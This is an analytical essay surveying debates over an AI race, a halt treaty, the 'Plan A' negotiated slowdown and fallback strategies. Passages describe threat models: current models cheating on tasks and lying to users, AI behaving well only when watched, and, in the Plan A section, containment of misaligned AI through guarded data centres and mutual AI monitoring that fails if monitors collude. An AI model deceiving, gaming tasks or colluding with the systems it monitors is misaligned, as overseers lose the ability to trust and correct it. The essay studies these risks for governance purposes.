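Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so a lead of a year or two could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's lead over Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War. The coalition's weapons were 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's, and it destroyed one of the world's largest armies in a 100-hour ground war, losing 292 people while killing tens of thousands. A lead in superintelligence might even allow a country to find and destroy a rival's nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner thinks China could compete, because it can build power stations faster than America and could steal the algorithms it lacks.

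Aschenbrenner calls the hope for a safety treaty "fanciful" because he thinks an agreement on AI would resemble an agreement to have no nuclear weapons at all. That would be much less stable than the arms reductions of the 1980s. When the United States and the Soviet Union cut their nuclear arsenals, each kept thousands of warheads, so a side that cheated by building more could not have overwhelmed the other. If no country had nuclear weapons, one that secretly built a few could dominate everyone else. Similarly, if a few months' lead in AI is decisive, each side will be tempted to cheat and will fear that the other is about to.

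In his view, so, safety has to come from a large lead. If the United States were two years ahead, it could pause for six months during an intelligence explosion to make sure its systems were safe, but a two-month lead would leave "no margin at all". Once it was clearly winning, it would offer China a deal, promising not to interfere in Chinese affairs and to share the peaceful benefits in return for safety rules.

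The plan's main weakness is that it depends on the size of the lead. The companies in *AI 2027* are three to nine months apart, and Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that publicly available AI trails the most advanced by a few months at most. If the United States follows Aschenbrenner's advice and its lead stays that short, it will be in the close race that he considers most dangerous. The plan also offers China terms when it is about to lose permanently. China might accept them, but it might attack first, and Aschenbrenner himself expects the incentives for first strikes to be "tremendous". The winner would then have to grant generous terms when it no longer needed to.

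Häggström praises *Situational Awareness* as the most insightful account available of what people inside the leading laboratories think, but considers it too optimistic about alignment and too pessimistic about cooperation, a combination he calls "super dangerous". He objects in particular to Aschenbrenner's assumption that the Chinese Communist Party would hold back from a project that could destroy the world only if a clearly superior United States forced it to.

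The charge that Aschenbrenner gives too little reason for this combination is only partly fair. He does argue for his pessimism about treaties, and he admits that the intelligence explosion will bring "extreme safety risks". But he doesn't show that a lead would give enough time to deal with them. The two possible errors also make each other worse. If alignment takes ten years, a two-year lead will be too short, and if China would have agreed to slow down, the race will have lost the years that alignment needed.

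Aschenbrenner's optimism may come partly from expecting society to insist on safety. In his March 2023 essay *Want to win the AGI race?*, he wrote that "society really cares about safety", so a developer might be able to use its AI only as far as it could align it. A company that wanted to win would then have to solve alignment. This is hard to reconcile with his later warning that, in a tight race, America would almost certainly rush ahead whatever the risks.

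Other critics doubt that China is racing the way Aschenbrenner fears. *Response to Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness* says that Chinese leaders' appetite for AGI seemed "remarkably small" at the time, and predicts that a race would worry them more than excite them. In *The Leopold Model*, Mowshowitz adds that someone who reasons like Aschenbrenner won't ask whether that kind of reasoning is causing the race. An American government that announces it must win gives China a reason to compete. But this does not prove that American restraint would have kept China out, and China's intentions may have changed since 2024.

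### Sleepwalk bias

A more general objection to the pessimistic argument is that people tend to underestimate how hard others will work to avoid a disaster they can see coming. The philosopher Stefan Schubert named this tendency *sleepwalk bias* in *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk* (2016). Marx predicted that the ruling classes would fail to prevent a revolution. Others predicted that computers would fail en masse at the start of 2000, or that the world would run out of resources. Schubert thinks that in most of these cases a catastrophe could have happened, but people prevented it through effort and ingenuity that the predictions had left out.

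Schubert suggests two causes. Extending a trend is easier than working out how people will react to it, and people confuse warnings with predictions. A warning describes what will happen unless someone acts, whereas a prediction, in the strict sense, takes into account all relevant factors, including what people are likely to do. Someone can soundly warn that "at this rate the river will flood the town" while expecting the town to build a dam.

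Experts have a motive to blur the difference between predicting disaster and warning what would happen if nobody acted. Everyone knows that people will take some action against a serious danger, so the warning can sound harmless. A flat prediction of disaster is more frightening and may be *self-defeating*, meaning that it frightens people into preventing what it predicts.

*Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating*, a later post that builds on Schubert's, proposes that forecasters give separate probabilities for what happens if society responds and if it does not. Suppose two people agree that disaster has an 80% chance if society does little about AI and a 10% chance if it responds vigorously. If the first thinks a vigorous response has a 25% chance, her overall estimate is about 63%. If the second thinks it has a 75% chance, his is about 28%. They disagree only about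 how likely society is to respond vigorously, though their overall estimates make it sound as if they disagree about AI.

A reader of that post pointed out that a forecast can influence the outcome and still be accurate. For example, announcing a 0% risk might make people complacent and leave the real risk at 60%, while announcing 100% might scare them into reducing it to 20%. If the real risk falls steadily as the announced figure rises, a forecaster who announces 43% will be right, because people's reaction will leave the risk at 43%. An expert therefore doesn't have to choose between being truthful and being useful, though finding the right number requires guessing how people will react.

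*AI 2027* is harder to criticize this way than it may seem. It was meant as a forecast and not just a warning, and people in the scenario do react, with protests, congressional subpoenas, and international summits that demand a pause. But most of this happens in October 2027, two months before superintelligence arrives. A critic therefore has to argue that the public would react sooner, or that leaders would pay more attention.

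Matthew Barnett argued in November 2023 that society was already responding to AI risk. *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk* criticises AI risk stories for assuming that society will notice the danger too late or do little about it, and predicts a response approaching "the attention and diligence it deserves". One of its main pieces of evidence was President Biden's executive order on AI safety, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. Interest in AI risk continued to grow, so the reversal does not refute Barnett, but it shows that a government's first response may not last.

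### Restraint that nobody had tried

Schubert's argument is about forecasts, and Grace made a similar complaint about strategy in a 2022 essay that collects the reasons people worried about AI gave for dismissing a slowdown. Some reasons were strategic, such as that a slowdown might let less careful developers or countries win, or might offend AI researchers whose goodwill mattered for safety. Grace suspected that other motives were more personal: some people hoped that AI would cure ageing in time to save them, some disliked siding with opponents of technology, and some pictured sabotage or terrorism whenever anyone mentioned slowing AI, rather than far more ordinary steps such as persuading funders and laboratories. Grace compared them to a friend who doesn't want to go to the beach and finds a new obstacle each time you remove one.

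The essay's main evidence is a list of valuable technologies that societies have held back over worries about safety or ethics. From the 1970s until the 2000s, American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year. Many countries have limited nuclear power, genetically modified food and geoengineering experiments. Hardly anyone pursues cloning humans or genetically modifying babies, even though a country that did might gain an advantage and no treaty got every government to agree. China imprisoned a scientist who edited the genes of human embryos that became babies.

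These cases undermine the belief that people will build any technology that is useful enough. They are weaker evidence about a race for military dominance, because a country that gives up cloning does not expect a rival to use cloning to disable its armed forces within a year. The closest match among them is nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Grace concedes that these may be on the list only because they are not very useful, and several major powers built nuclear weapons anyway.

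Grace also argues that people can coordinate without a treaty that everyone is tempted to break. The whole world avoids eating sand, for example, because nobody benefits from it. If advanced AI would probably kill the people who built it, spreading accurate information might be enough to stop them. If some still wanted to build it, stigma and similar laws in different countries could deter many of them. This works best if the danger is great and widely recognized. Someone who puts the risk at 10% and expects the winner to dominate the world may still prefer to build, and in Grace's own rough models of a race, the best choice depends on such numbers.

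The essay also questions the habit of asking only what America should do. If the United States would gladly slow down were it not for China, China could propose that both slow down, and the United States would accept. In *AI 2027*, China makes roughly this offer, and the United States refuses. Both accounts are speculative, but together they suggest that pessimists should worry at least as much about whether the leading country is willing to stop as about whether the other would cheat.

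Grace claimed only that slowing AI deserved serious thought, and guessed tentatively that it would help. That claim seems to have had a large effect. In a later review of *Let's think about slowing down AI* on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, one reader said that slowing down AI became a much more common goal around the time the essay appeared. The complaint that people dismiss restraint without considering it was therefore fairer in 2022 than it is now, when a co-author of *AI 2027* is campaigning for a slowdown.

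### Fast disasters and first attempts

Schubert called the sleepwalking bias only a *pro tanto* reason to worry less, one that other reasons may outweigh. He also gave examples of people who did sleepwalk into disaster, including the First World War, the 2008 financial crisis and climate change. One reader added the *Titanic*, which took more than two and a half hours to sink while many lifeboats left partly empty.

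Counting cases on either side is problematic because when a predicted disaster fails to happen, people may have prevented it, or the danger may never have been serious. Showing that forecasters are usually too gloomy would require a representative sample of old predictions, which another reader of Schubert's post observed would be hard to collect.

Schubert more usefully asks when sleepwalking is likely. He lists five conditions: the disaster arrives too fast for people to react, it is hard to see coming, voters find it less pressing than their everyday concerns, conflict or free-riding hinders a response, or the problem is technically harder than people expected. The pessimistic argument about AI involves all of these to some degree. In the scenario it describes, progress takes a year and happens mostly inside laboratories, rivals distrust each other, and alignment may be harder than it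 looks. Schubert himself mentions AGI as a possible example of a danger that people might not see in time. So although the bias may be common, there is little reason to assume that it explains pessimists' fears about a fast takeoff.

Most of the successes also gave people room to make mistakes. Engineers knew the date of the year 2000 problem well in advance and could test their repairs before it arrived. Governments that passed weak environmental laws could pass stronger ones later. In a passage Grace quotes, Yudkowsky says alignment lacks both advantages. Researchers face a deadline because chips and knowledge spread, so weaker developers will eventually be able to build dangerous AI even if the leaders refrain. They must also succeed on the "first critical try", because an AI able to take over may not let anyone correct it. He thinks either constraint alone would be frightening by historical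 standards.

Grace replies that even a delay of a couple of years would be valuable. Researchers could learn more, relations between governments could improve, and public opinion could change as quickly as it did at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. There would also be more time for learning by release and for a warning shot. The length of the takeoff is therefore crucial to the dispute. If the final stretch takes five years instead of one, which *AI 2027* treats as possible, the disasters people averted in the past become a much better guide.

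## The case for an international agreement to halt or slow down

An international agreement could lengthen the last stage of AI development, giving people more time to notice and correct mistakes. Two groups have proposed one in detail. In November 2025, researchers at MIRI published a draft treaty for a halt. In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, published a plan for a negotiated slowdown. Both proposals start with a deal between the United States and China, and neither group thinks the political support for one exists yet. They differ mainly over how capable AI should become before development stops.

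### Why some people want a halt

Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would wipe out humanity. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) presents a draft treaty that starts from this claim and outlines the reasons for it. Developers use an automated process to adjust billions or trillions of numbers until an AI does well in training, rather than writing its behaviour line by line. Nobody can read those numbers well enough to explain a particular choice, let alone set the system's goals by hand. A superintelligence with the wrong goals might kill people to stop them from building a rival, or as a side effect of pursuing something else.

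Current models cheat on tasks and lie to users despite their developers' efforts, so training does not reliably produce the behaviour developers intend. These failures do not show how much worse later ones will be, and Yudkowsky and Soares are far more certain about that than most experts. Scher and colleagues offer a second argument that does not depend on certainty. Many experts put the chance of extinction from AI at around 10%. Nuclear regulators demand strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people, so by the same standard a 10% risk would justify a halt.

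That argument is strong if a halt would lower the risk, but much weaker if a halt would only move development to countries that had not agreed to it.

Some support for a ban already exists. Scher and colleagues note in a 2026 conference version of the paper that tens of thousands of people signed a statement in late 2025 calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it.

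### The MIRI treaty

A country that stops alone gains little time. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but did nothing about the rest of the world, another developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. The proposed treaty would therefore begin with an executive council of the United States and China. The council would offer other countries security and access to computing if they joined, and could threaten sanctions if they refused.

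The treaty would limit the computation that a developer may use to train a new model, measured in floating-point operations, each a single arithmetic operation performed by a chip. Training runs above 10²⁴ operations would be illegal, runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need permission and supervision, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. The upper limit is low by recent standards, since DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, two open-weight models from 2025, each took four to five times as much. People could keep using existing models, and companies could still develop specialised systems such as self-driving cars.

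To enforce the limits, governments would locate existing AI chips, track new ones and inspect how their owners use them. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips outside an inspected facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

The treaty also bans research that would bring superintelligence closer. Scher and colleagues agree that banning research is normally a bad idea, but they think limits on computation would soon fail without such a ban. By one estimate they cite, better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds every year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take about 10²² in a little over four years, and anyone could then train it without permission. A single discovery can also bring years of progress. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the computation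 needed by a factor of about seven.

Only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, so inspectors could interview many of them and governments could protect whistleblowers. But restricting what people may study is more intrusive than restricting warehouses full of chips.

The halt might last for decades. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting it only when alignment researchers have had years of success solving problems, governments can prevent misuse, and a cautious project under global supervision is ready to continue. They would introduce the treaty in stages, as countries have often done with arms control, starting with openness and confidence-building measures that require little sacrifice.

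Scher and colleagues acknowledge that under an agreement people would lose the benefits of more capable AI, the United States would give up its lead, inspections might leak secrets, and AI companies and financial markets would suffer. Governments could also abuse their new powers over chips and researchers. But Scher and colleagues think the present course carries a worse risk of abuse, because whoever first built an obedient superintelligence might rule without opposition, and today that could be between one and ten people.

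Scher and colleagues also argue against waiting to pause until later, because nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous, and it is easier to stop people from training a dangerous model than to control how they use it once it exists. For the same reason, they want the halt to begin before AI can automate AI research. As of December 2026, AI already does much of the research inside the leading companies, so that point is close or has partly passed. A treaty signed now might therefore have to restrict the use of existing models as well, which they acknowledge would require more invasive controls.

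The proposal is weakest in explaining how governments would come to sign. Scher and colleagues believe that leaders who understood the danger would find the will to act. But they also quote Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, putting the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10–25%, and Anthropic is among the leaders of the AI race. Elon Musk has said he takes part because the race would happen without him. Scher and colleagues call this a collective action problem, and in such a problem understanding the danger is not enough unless each developer also trusts the others to stop.

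### What Plan A proposes

*AI 2040: Plan A*, by the AI Futures Project, uses a story to recommend what governments should do. The story is not a forecast, though the group considers the plan plausible enough to aim for. In it, the United States and China delay the arrival of superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

Plan A is one of five options they describe. In Plan B, America sabotages its rivals' AI projects to gain time. In Plan C, America uses its existing lead to work on safety. Plan D is a race to superintelligence, and Plan S is a complete shutdown.

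The story begins much like *AI 2027*. A series of alarming advances makes AI the main issue of the 2028 presidential election, and in 2029 the president proposes joint regulation to China. According to hardlyworking1's *Executive summary*, each country first declares its computing infrastructure, and then the whole world temporarily stops training new models. After long negotiations, training resumes under new rules, in data centres that both countries can inspect.

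The first of the plan's four principles is to buy time. Kokotajlo wants to replace the race with what Rodriguez and Cox summarize as "roughly a decade of slower, transparent development". This would give researchers time to work on alignment and governments time to keep power from concentrating in a few hands.

The second is *total research transparency*. AI companies would publish their algorithms and training code but keep private the weights of their finished models, which are the numbers that make a model work. Outsiders could then check whether a system was safe. *Total research transparency would be nice* says the whole system of regulation depends on this transparency, since each country would see the other's research before deciding what to prohibit.

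Publication would also make it less profitable to discover better algorithms, because competitors could copy them immediately. The AI Futures Project regards this as an advantage. It would rather see AI improve through the use of more chips, because governments can switch off a data centre but cannot make people forget an algorithm.

The third principle is *broad diffusion*, or spreading AI and its benefits among more companies and countries instead of letting a few laboratories keep the best systems. The fourth is *reversibility*. The two powers would place data centres where each could destroy the other's, with some in Canada and Mongolia. If either thought the other was about to build something catastrophic, it could destroy the computing power needed, but it would lose its own as well.

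Alexander, who wrote parts of both scenarios, explains the later stages in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. In the early 2030s, companies train more capable AI under a ceiling that America and China raise together. In the mid-2030s, they pause when AI reaches the level of the best human experts and use millions or billions of these systems to work on alignment. Around 2040, if governments are confident of success, the development of superintelligence begins and they give aligned AI the final say over things like nuclear weapons, while people still make ordinary policy.

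During the pause, safety depends on guarding the AI systems closely enough that even misaligned ones could not do much harm. The systems run in data centres whose outside connections are so slow that copying a model over them would take decades. AI systems from rival companies and countries monitor one another and report anything suspicious to people. This arrangement would not contain a superintelligence, and it would fail if the monitors cooperated with the systems they monitor, as the American and Chinese systems do in one ending of *AI 2027*.

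Even with the slowdown, change would feel fast to anyone living through it. In *AI 2040* the economy roughly doubles each year, and by the mid-2030s only 8% of Americans have paid jobs, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Governments support everyone else with a "citizen's dividend", which in Alexander's account rises from $25,000 per person in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, after adjusting for falling prices.

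### Stopping now or stopping later

| | MIRI treaty | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| How capable may AI become? | About as capable as existing models | As capable as the best human experts, by about 2035 |
| Training new models | Illegal above 10²⁴ operations | Legal in inspected data centres, under a rising ceiling |
| Research on better algorithms | Banned if it leads towards superintelligence | Published, with only the most dangerous kinds banned |
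| Who does most of the alignment research? | People | AI systems, under guard |
| When does it end? | When alignment is solved, perhaps after decades | Around 2040, if alignment is solved by then |

The AI Futures Project proposes Plan A rather than a halt, but one of its team told readers that Plan S, the proposal for a halt, was serious and "might even be better than Plan A". The team decided against Plan S mainly because they think it would be harder to get people to agree to and would eventually collapse, after which countries would resume the race roughly where they had left it. They think an agreement that let AI improve would at least have used the time to learn how more capable systems behave and to put them to work on alignment.

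Alexander gives other reasons not to wait too long. A hidden project might succeed, and cheaper chips and better algorithms might eventually let an ordinary university laboratory train a dangerous system. Waiting for AI to become safe also delays its help against pandemics and nuclear war.

However, Plan A also needs an agreement that lasts. If nobody has solved alignment by 2040, it would extend the pause indefinitely. The world would then be in a halt, but with AI as capable as the best human experts and far more chips than it has today. If halts tend to collapse, this one would collapse at a much more dangerous point than a halt that started now.

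Advocates of a halt also doubt that Plan A would slow research enough. One reader objected that scientists might discover an algorithm efficient enough to produce superintelligence on modest hardware, and the plan would have them publish it. This reader wanted to restrict what researchers can share, and to station Chinese officials in American laboratories and American officials in Chinese ones. The project replied that such restrictions would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Another reader noted that the two governments most able to use the secret algorithm would both know it under this arrangement, and either could run it without the other noticing.

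Another critic of the plan imagined how regulators might fail to stop a discovery. In this scenario, an Indian company publishes a new set of training data that makes its AI more pleasant to use. Academics suspect that the data also makes the AI smarter, but the paper leaves out important details. American regulators are busy with complaints about bias and about a floating data centre that harms fish. By the time they act, companies elsewhere have copied the technique. A month later, tests suggest that the technique makes AI more likely to scheme, and the president has to decide whether to threaten other countries over a slightly worse test score. The critic guessed that such a regulatory system could slow progress by a factor of two at most.

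The same critic preferred dismantling the supply chain for advanced chips. Governments would destroy many of the existing chips, the factories that make them, and the specialised machines those factories use. If the agreement later collapsed, countries would need 10 to 20 years to rebuild the industry and train advanced AI again. In the meantime, they could negotiate a new agreement.

This is a good answer to the fear that a halt would collapse, because rebuilding alone would take at least as long as Plan A's whole delay. It is a weaker answer to the worry about getting people to agree. The critic thinks the resulting stock market crash would be at most about twice as bad as under Plan A, but leaders would also have to destroy an industry they consider vital before they knew whether the danger was real. The MIRI treaty leaves the chips intact for a similar reason. Scher and colleagues accept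 that this would shorten the warning if a country broke the treaty, but they want people to be able to keep using safe AI.

One of Plan A's authors called dismantling the chip industry "plausibly as good or better", but worried about hidden projects. A hundred thousand secret chips might give a country a decisive advantage in a world without data centres, though they would give it little in a world full of them. The critic replied that spies would probably discover such a project, and that even a clever AI would struggle to build an army in a world with few robots or advanced computers.

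The deepest disagreement is over whether AI at the level of human experts can help solve alignment. Scher and colleagues doubt it, because early systems might not be able to solve such hard problems quickly, and systems that could might be too dangerous to use. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's survey of reactions, *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Soares expects people and AI working together to settle on wrong answers and proceed anyway. But Soares also calls Plan A the best concrete vision of a good future yet, and thinks that attempting it might produce enough evidence of danger to make leaders switch to Plan S.

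A commenter on *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* doubted that the pause could work, because millions of AI systems as capable as top experts would surely produce a superintelligence within a few years. The authors answered a similar objection by saying that the pause should come earlier if guards cannot contain systems at that level. That is sensible, but governments would have to recognise the limit before they cross it, and Scher and colleagues argue that nobody knows how to do so.

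Stopping early would also deprive alignment researchers of more capable systems to study. The economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok asked what anyone could have learned from a pause in 2023 that would have made the models of 2026 safer. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project replied that Plan A lets AI improve for several more years before it pauses. Tabarrok's objection therefore applies much more to the MIRI treaty, which would stop AI at or below its present level. Advocates of a halt need to name alignment research that people could do without more capable systems.

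### Critics who want neither

Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, rejects the idea of a grand plan. In *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, the AI Futures Project quotes and answers nine of his objections. One is that a scenario fixes its assumptions in advance. Krier argues that readers have to accept that AI will spread quickly, that growth will explode and that AI systems will have drives of their own, and that the amount of detail makes these guesses look more coherent than they are. The AI researcher Richard Ngo, who helped improve the plan before publication, made the related complaint that readers cannot easily tell which events are goals and which are included for realism.

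The project defends its scenario format as a way to test policies, which its authors call "scenario scrutiny", according to Lawfare. When they wrote the story out, they found that ideas they liked often contradicted other parts of the plan, and they had to choose between them. They also acknowledge that they mixed up what should happen with what would happen, and they published a separate list of assumptions to help. This exercise can reveal policies that conflict with each other, but it is much worse at revealing a false premise that all the policies share.

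Krier would rather rely on trial and error. The project replies that its plan allows ten more years of it. Both sides therefore favour learning from mistakes, but they disagree about whether anyone could still learn from an early mistake with superintelligence.

Krier's objection about state power is harder to answer. Under Plan A, governments could tap data centres' networks and shut down 90% of the computing power used for training. Krier argues that states have caused most of history's horrors, and that the plan's inspectors would look for countries that break the agreement, not for governments that abuse it. The authors reply that an American president can already commandeer a company under the Defense Production Act or block exports of its models, and that transparency would let the public and other countries see what the government sees. In the later discussion, one author conceded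 that the plan would involve governments in AI more than they are now, and that this is a drawback if they will use the power badly.

In *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, the pseudonymous blogger 1a3orn gives figures for the loss of privacy. The plan reserves the equivalent of 100,000 H100 chips for AI services that never keep customers' data. Another 100 million could offer weaker privacy, and 100 billion would offer none. If the world used all of this capacity, only about one chip in a million would give full privacy, in an economy where people used AI for almost everything.

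Kokotajlo replied that Plan A would still work with far more private use, and that surveillance would probably be worse in a race. This may be true, but it does not explain what would make governments follow the privacy rules. America has a strong reason to check that China is not training a forbidden model, but much less reason to check that the Chinese government is not reading its citizens' conversations.

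Some readers complained that the project's reply to Krier unfairly listed ordinary disagreements as misrepresentations, including one about how much of the profit AI companies would capture.

Other critics focus on the economics. In *Superintelligence soon* (2026), the policy analyst James Pethokoukis calls one of the scenario's key premises plainly absurd. He argues that even readers who accept its assumptions about technology should find its economic argument weak, and he therefore doubts the policies built on it. Krier rejects the forecast of 50% growth in 2032 because the model behind it moves too quickly from AI that can perform tasks to robots that are reliable, legal and able to replace nearly all workers.

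Mowshowitz also considers the growth figures too optimistic but thinks the recommendations would still hold if growth were lower. That seems right for the limits on training, which are meant to prevent a catastrophe, but it is less clear that the agreement would keep its political support. The dividend is supposed to compensate people who lose their jobs, so if AI replaced workers without producing such enormous growth, voters might turn against the agreement.

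The researcher Tom Davidson worries that Plan A would build up "dry tinder". It slows the improvement of algorithms but lets companies build huge numbers of chips. If the agreement ended suddenly, developers could use all of those chips at once, and AI might improve even faster than it would have without a slowdown. To prevent this, Plan A relies on each side being able to destroy the other's chips if the agreement broke down. That might work if one government clearly defected, but it seems less dependable if both governments lost interest in the agreement and neither wanted to wreck its own economy.

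Many critics in Mowshowitz's survey consider these details irrelevant because they do not expect superintelligence soon. Mowshowitz does expect it, and does not endorse Plan A as written, but agrees that anyone who expects AI to remain a normal technology should oppose the plan. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, is unsure which to expect. If superintelligence were certain to arrive around 2030, Buterin would lean towards Plan A because, although it is naive, "every other option is naive squared". Buterin notices that people who call Plan A naive about cooperation often assume, without argument, that superintelligence will go well by itself.

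### Does Plan A take American wisdom for granted?

Alexander openly says that America is wise in the story "by narrative fiat". Other countries behave as the authors think they really would, and even try to cheat. Making America wise is not necessarily a mistake, because making a recommendation always means imagining that someone will follow it. Kokotajlo told Axios that it is worth recommending what would be good even if the audience probably won't listen.

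But the assumption covers the hardest step. In *AI 2027*, the United States refuses a deal because it is winning. Replying to 1a3orn, Kokotajlo agrees that the side behind generally has more reason to want one. In *AI 2040*, the United States is still ahead but proposes the deal anyway. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that a test of a policy cannot simply assume the political change the policy needs.

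The scenario does give American officials a motive to propose a deal. After repeated scares, they conclude that they have lost control of AI, but fear that China will overtake them if they slow down alone. A leader could sensibly want a deal then, because winning the race is worth little if the winner cannot control what it has built. This makes the American proposal believable, provided that officials come to fear their own AI more than China's. One reader of the scenario thought that unlikely by 2028, since most politicians do not even connect AI with China, and also asked why a frightened government would not simply take over the AI companies.

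The plan gives more attention to China's agreement, which is also uncertain. It argues that a country losing the race should welcome an enforced tie. 1a3orn replies that China is only about eight months behind in AI and ahead in batteries, robots and electricity generation, so its leaders may not think they need rescuing. Kokotajlo accepts that the argument would be much weaker if China caught up, or did not realise how much a few months could matter. Friedman adds that China's Communist Party sees technological independence as essential to its own security. The businessman Yishan Wong expects China to accept equality with America in AI but never a deal that confirms American superiority, while others expect America to insist on staying ahead.

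The United States would also have to keep making wise decisions for a long time. A deal made in 2029 would have to survive the presidential elections of 2032 and 2036 before superintelligence arrived. According to the plan, trustworthy AI forecasters will help voters and politicians see which policies work. These tools might help preserve an agreement, but most of them appear in the story after governments have signed it.

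It is also unclear how the two countries would settle their disputes. In one episode, set in 2031, a Chinese company finds a way for AI to keep learning while people use it. Chinese regulators consider this safe, but American regulators do not. The president calls Xi Jinping, they threaten and shout at each other, and Xi eventually agrees to a ban. 1a3orn points out that agreements normally include a procedure for resolving such conflicts, and countries would be reluctant to expose their economies to destruction without one. Experts might disagree for months about whether a new AI is dangerous, whereas radar can show that an enemy has launched missiles.

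Kokotajlo answered that the team had debated how much structure to include, would gladly adopt a better system, and still considered their version better than no agreement. That is a reasonable defence of Plan A as a direction for policy, but it does not justify confidence that governments would keep making the right decisions, as they do in the story. 1a3orn could not tell whether the team was predicting this or hoping for it.

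Ryan Greenblatt, one of the people involved in the project, offers a better defence. He argues that the plan would still be useful if governments carried it out badly or only in part, because inspections and open research would help even without the rest and might make a stronger agreement possible later. His argument is probably right about transparency, but it is weaker for the chips, because a government that let companies build them in vast numbers and then abandoned the limits on their use would create the danger that Davidson describes.

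Buterin suggests that people who disagree about AI decide now which events would justify a slowdown, such as a terrible pandemic or unemployment above 25%, so that less depends on leaders being wise in a crisis. Both sides could accept this, since sceptics expect that none of these events will happen and worried people expect that some will. Mowshowitz likes the idea but asks who would make such an agreement and why anyone would honour it, since developers have already crossed several supposed red lines with little hesitation.

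## The case for acting without an agreement

Some people doubt both that the United States and China will agree on anything in time and that companies will solve alignment in the ordinary course of business. Even if they are right, much can be done without a broad agreement. Companies can protect their models from theft, governments can regulate their own companies, and rival states can threaten one another's data centres. Most of these steps still need some cooperation.

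### A playbook instead of a plan

In 2023, Holden Karnofsky responded to people who asked for a plan to avoid a catastrophe from misaligned AI. He thought people need a plan when they will certainly fail unless they reach several difficult goals, as when they start a company, but he didn't think avoiding an AI catastrophe was like that. He offered a "playbook" instead, a set of actions that each help a little if they partly succeed and a lot if they fully succeed, even if people neglect the others.

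Karnofsky argued that humanity has a "nontrivial" chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if the field of AI safety never grows and never makes a surprising discovery. Many of his readers rejected this claim. He thought the first AI systems of roughly human ability might be either easy or extremely hard to align. If they were easy to align, careful developers could use them for safety research and security, and a small lead over reckless developers could grow. He added that a nontrivial chance of survival was obviously not good enough.

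The playbook starts with alignment research, which could help even without a breakthrough. One convincing demonstration of an AI that behaved well only when it thought people were watching might persuade sceptics to accept stricter rules.

Standards and monitoring are another option. Companies might promise that if an AI could copy itself and survive on its own, they would not release it or scale it up until outsiders had checked its security and alignment. Karnofsky expected such a promise to help even though companies could easily game it, because a company that broke it would face bad publicity and unhappy staff, and because governments that decide to regulate tend to copy a system that already exists. The United States might then impose the rules abroad through sanctions, threats or cyberattacks, without a treaty.

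The most controversial part is building a successful but careful AI company. It could fund safety research, set a good example for its competitors, and use a lead of several months to have AI do a lot of alignment work. Karnofsky called this the trickiest of the four, because a company can always justify racing today by the good it could do later. He also disclosed that his wife is the president of Anthropic and owned a large stake in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

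The last part is information security. Karnofsky thought even imperfect protection would be worthwhile if it made stealing a model take months. Three years later, American companies are still far from able to keep out a hostile state, according to the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*.

*We need breadth-first AI safety plans*, a later post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives another reason to prefer many separate actions. It examines Google's safety plan of April 2025 and lists eight conditions that must all hold for the plan to work. Even if each condition independently had a 90% chance of holding, there would be only a 43% chance that all eight held.

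A playbook avoids that problem only if its parts fail independently, but in a fast takeoff several could fail together. If AI went from human level to far beyond it within weeks, alignment researchers, outside inspectors and the careful company would all run out of time. Karnofsky thought a takeoff that fast was possible but less likely than not.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for early work on digital money, raised a different objection. Suppose developers align the first human-level AI systems, but these systems are much better at making AI more capable than at the thinking needed to keep it safe. New ways to make serious mistakes would then arrive faster than the wisdom to avoid them. Dai suggested research to make AI better at philosophy.

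One reader doubted that a shortage of philosophy was the problem. The reader argued that wars start because people believe they are competing for limited resources, so the remedy is to give them more to share. Dai answered that Russia and Ukraine were both rich in resources and had shrinking populations, and that Europe had expanded its trade with Russia for years before the invasion. The reader conceded that prosperity doesn't guarantee peace. Karnofsky agreed that Dai's worry was major.

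The objection is serious because it applies even if alignment succeeds. There is also reason to expect the imbalance. Kokotajlo points out in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* that AI research is easy to grade, since anyone can see whether the resulting AI performs better. Developers can therefore train AI to do it. Nobody has a comparable test for good philosophy, and it may take years to see whether a diplomatic idea works.

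### Racing, and spending the lead

*AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project scenario that recommends a negotiated slowdown, describes more specific fallbacks. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) reports how much time Eli Lifland, a co-author of the scenario, thinks each would allow between AI fully automating coding and AI being able to take over. Lifland estimates that a slowdown agreed with China would make this period last about six years.

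| Plan | What happens | Length of the critical period |
|---|---|---|
| D | Everyone races at nearly full speed | About 1 year |
| C | The leading company spends some of its lead on safety | About 1.1 years |
| C+ | The American government also regulates its own companies | About 1.5 years |
| B | The United States sabotages China's AI projects and spends the larger lead on safety | About 2 years with cyberattacks, 3 with physical attacks |

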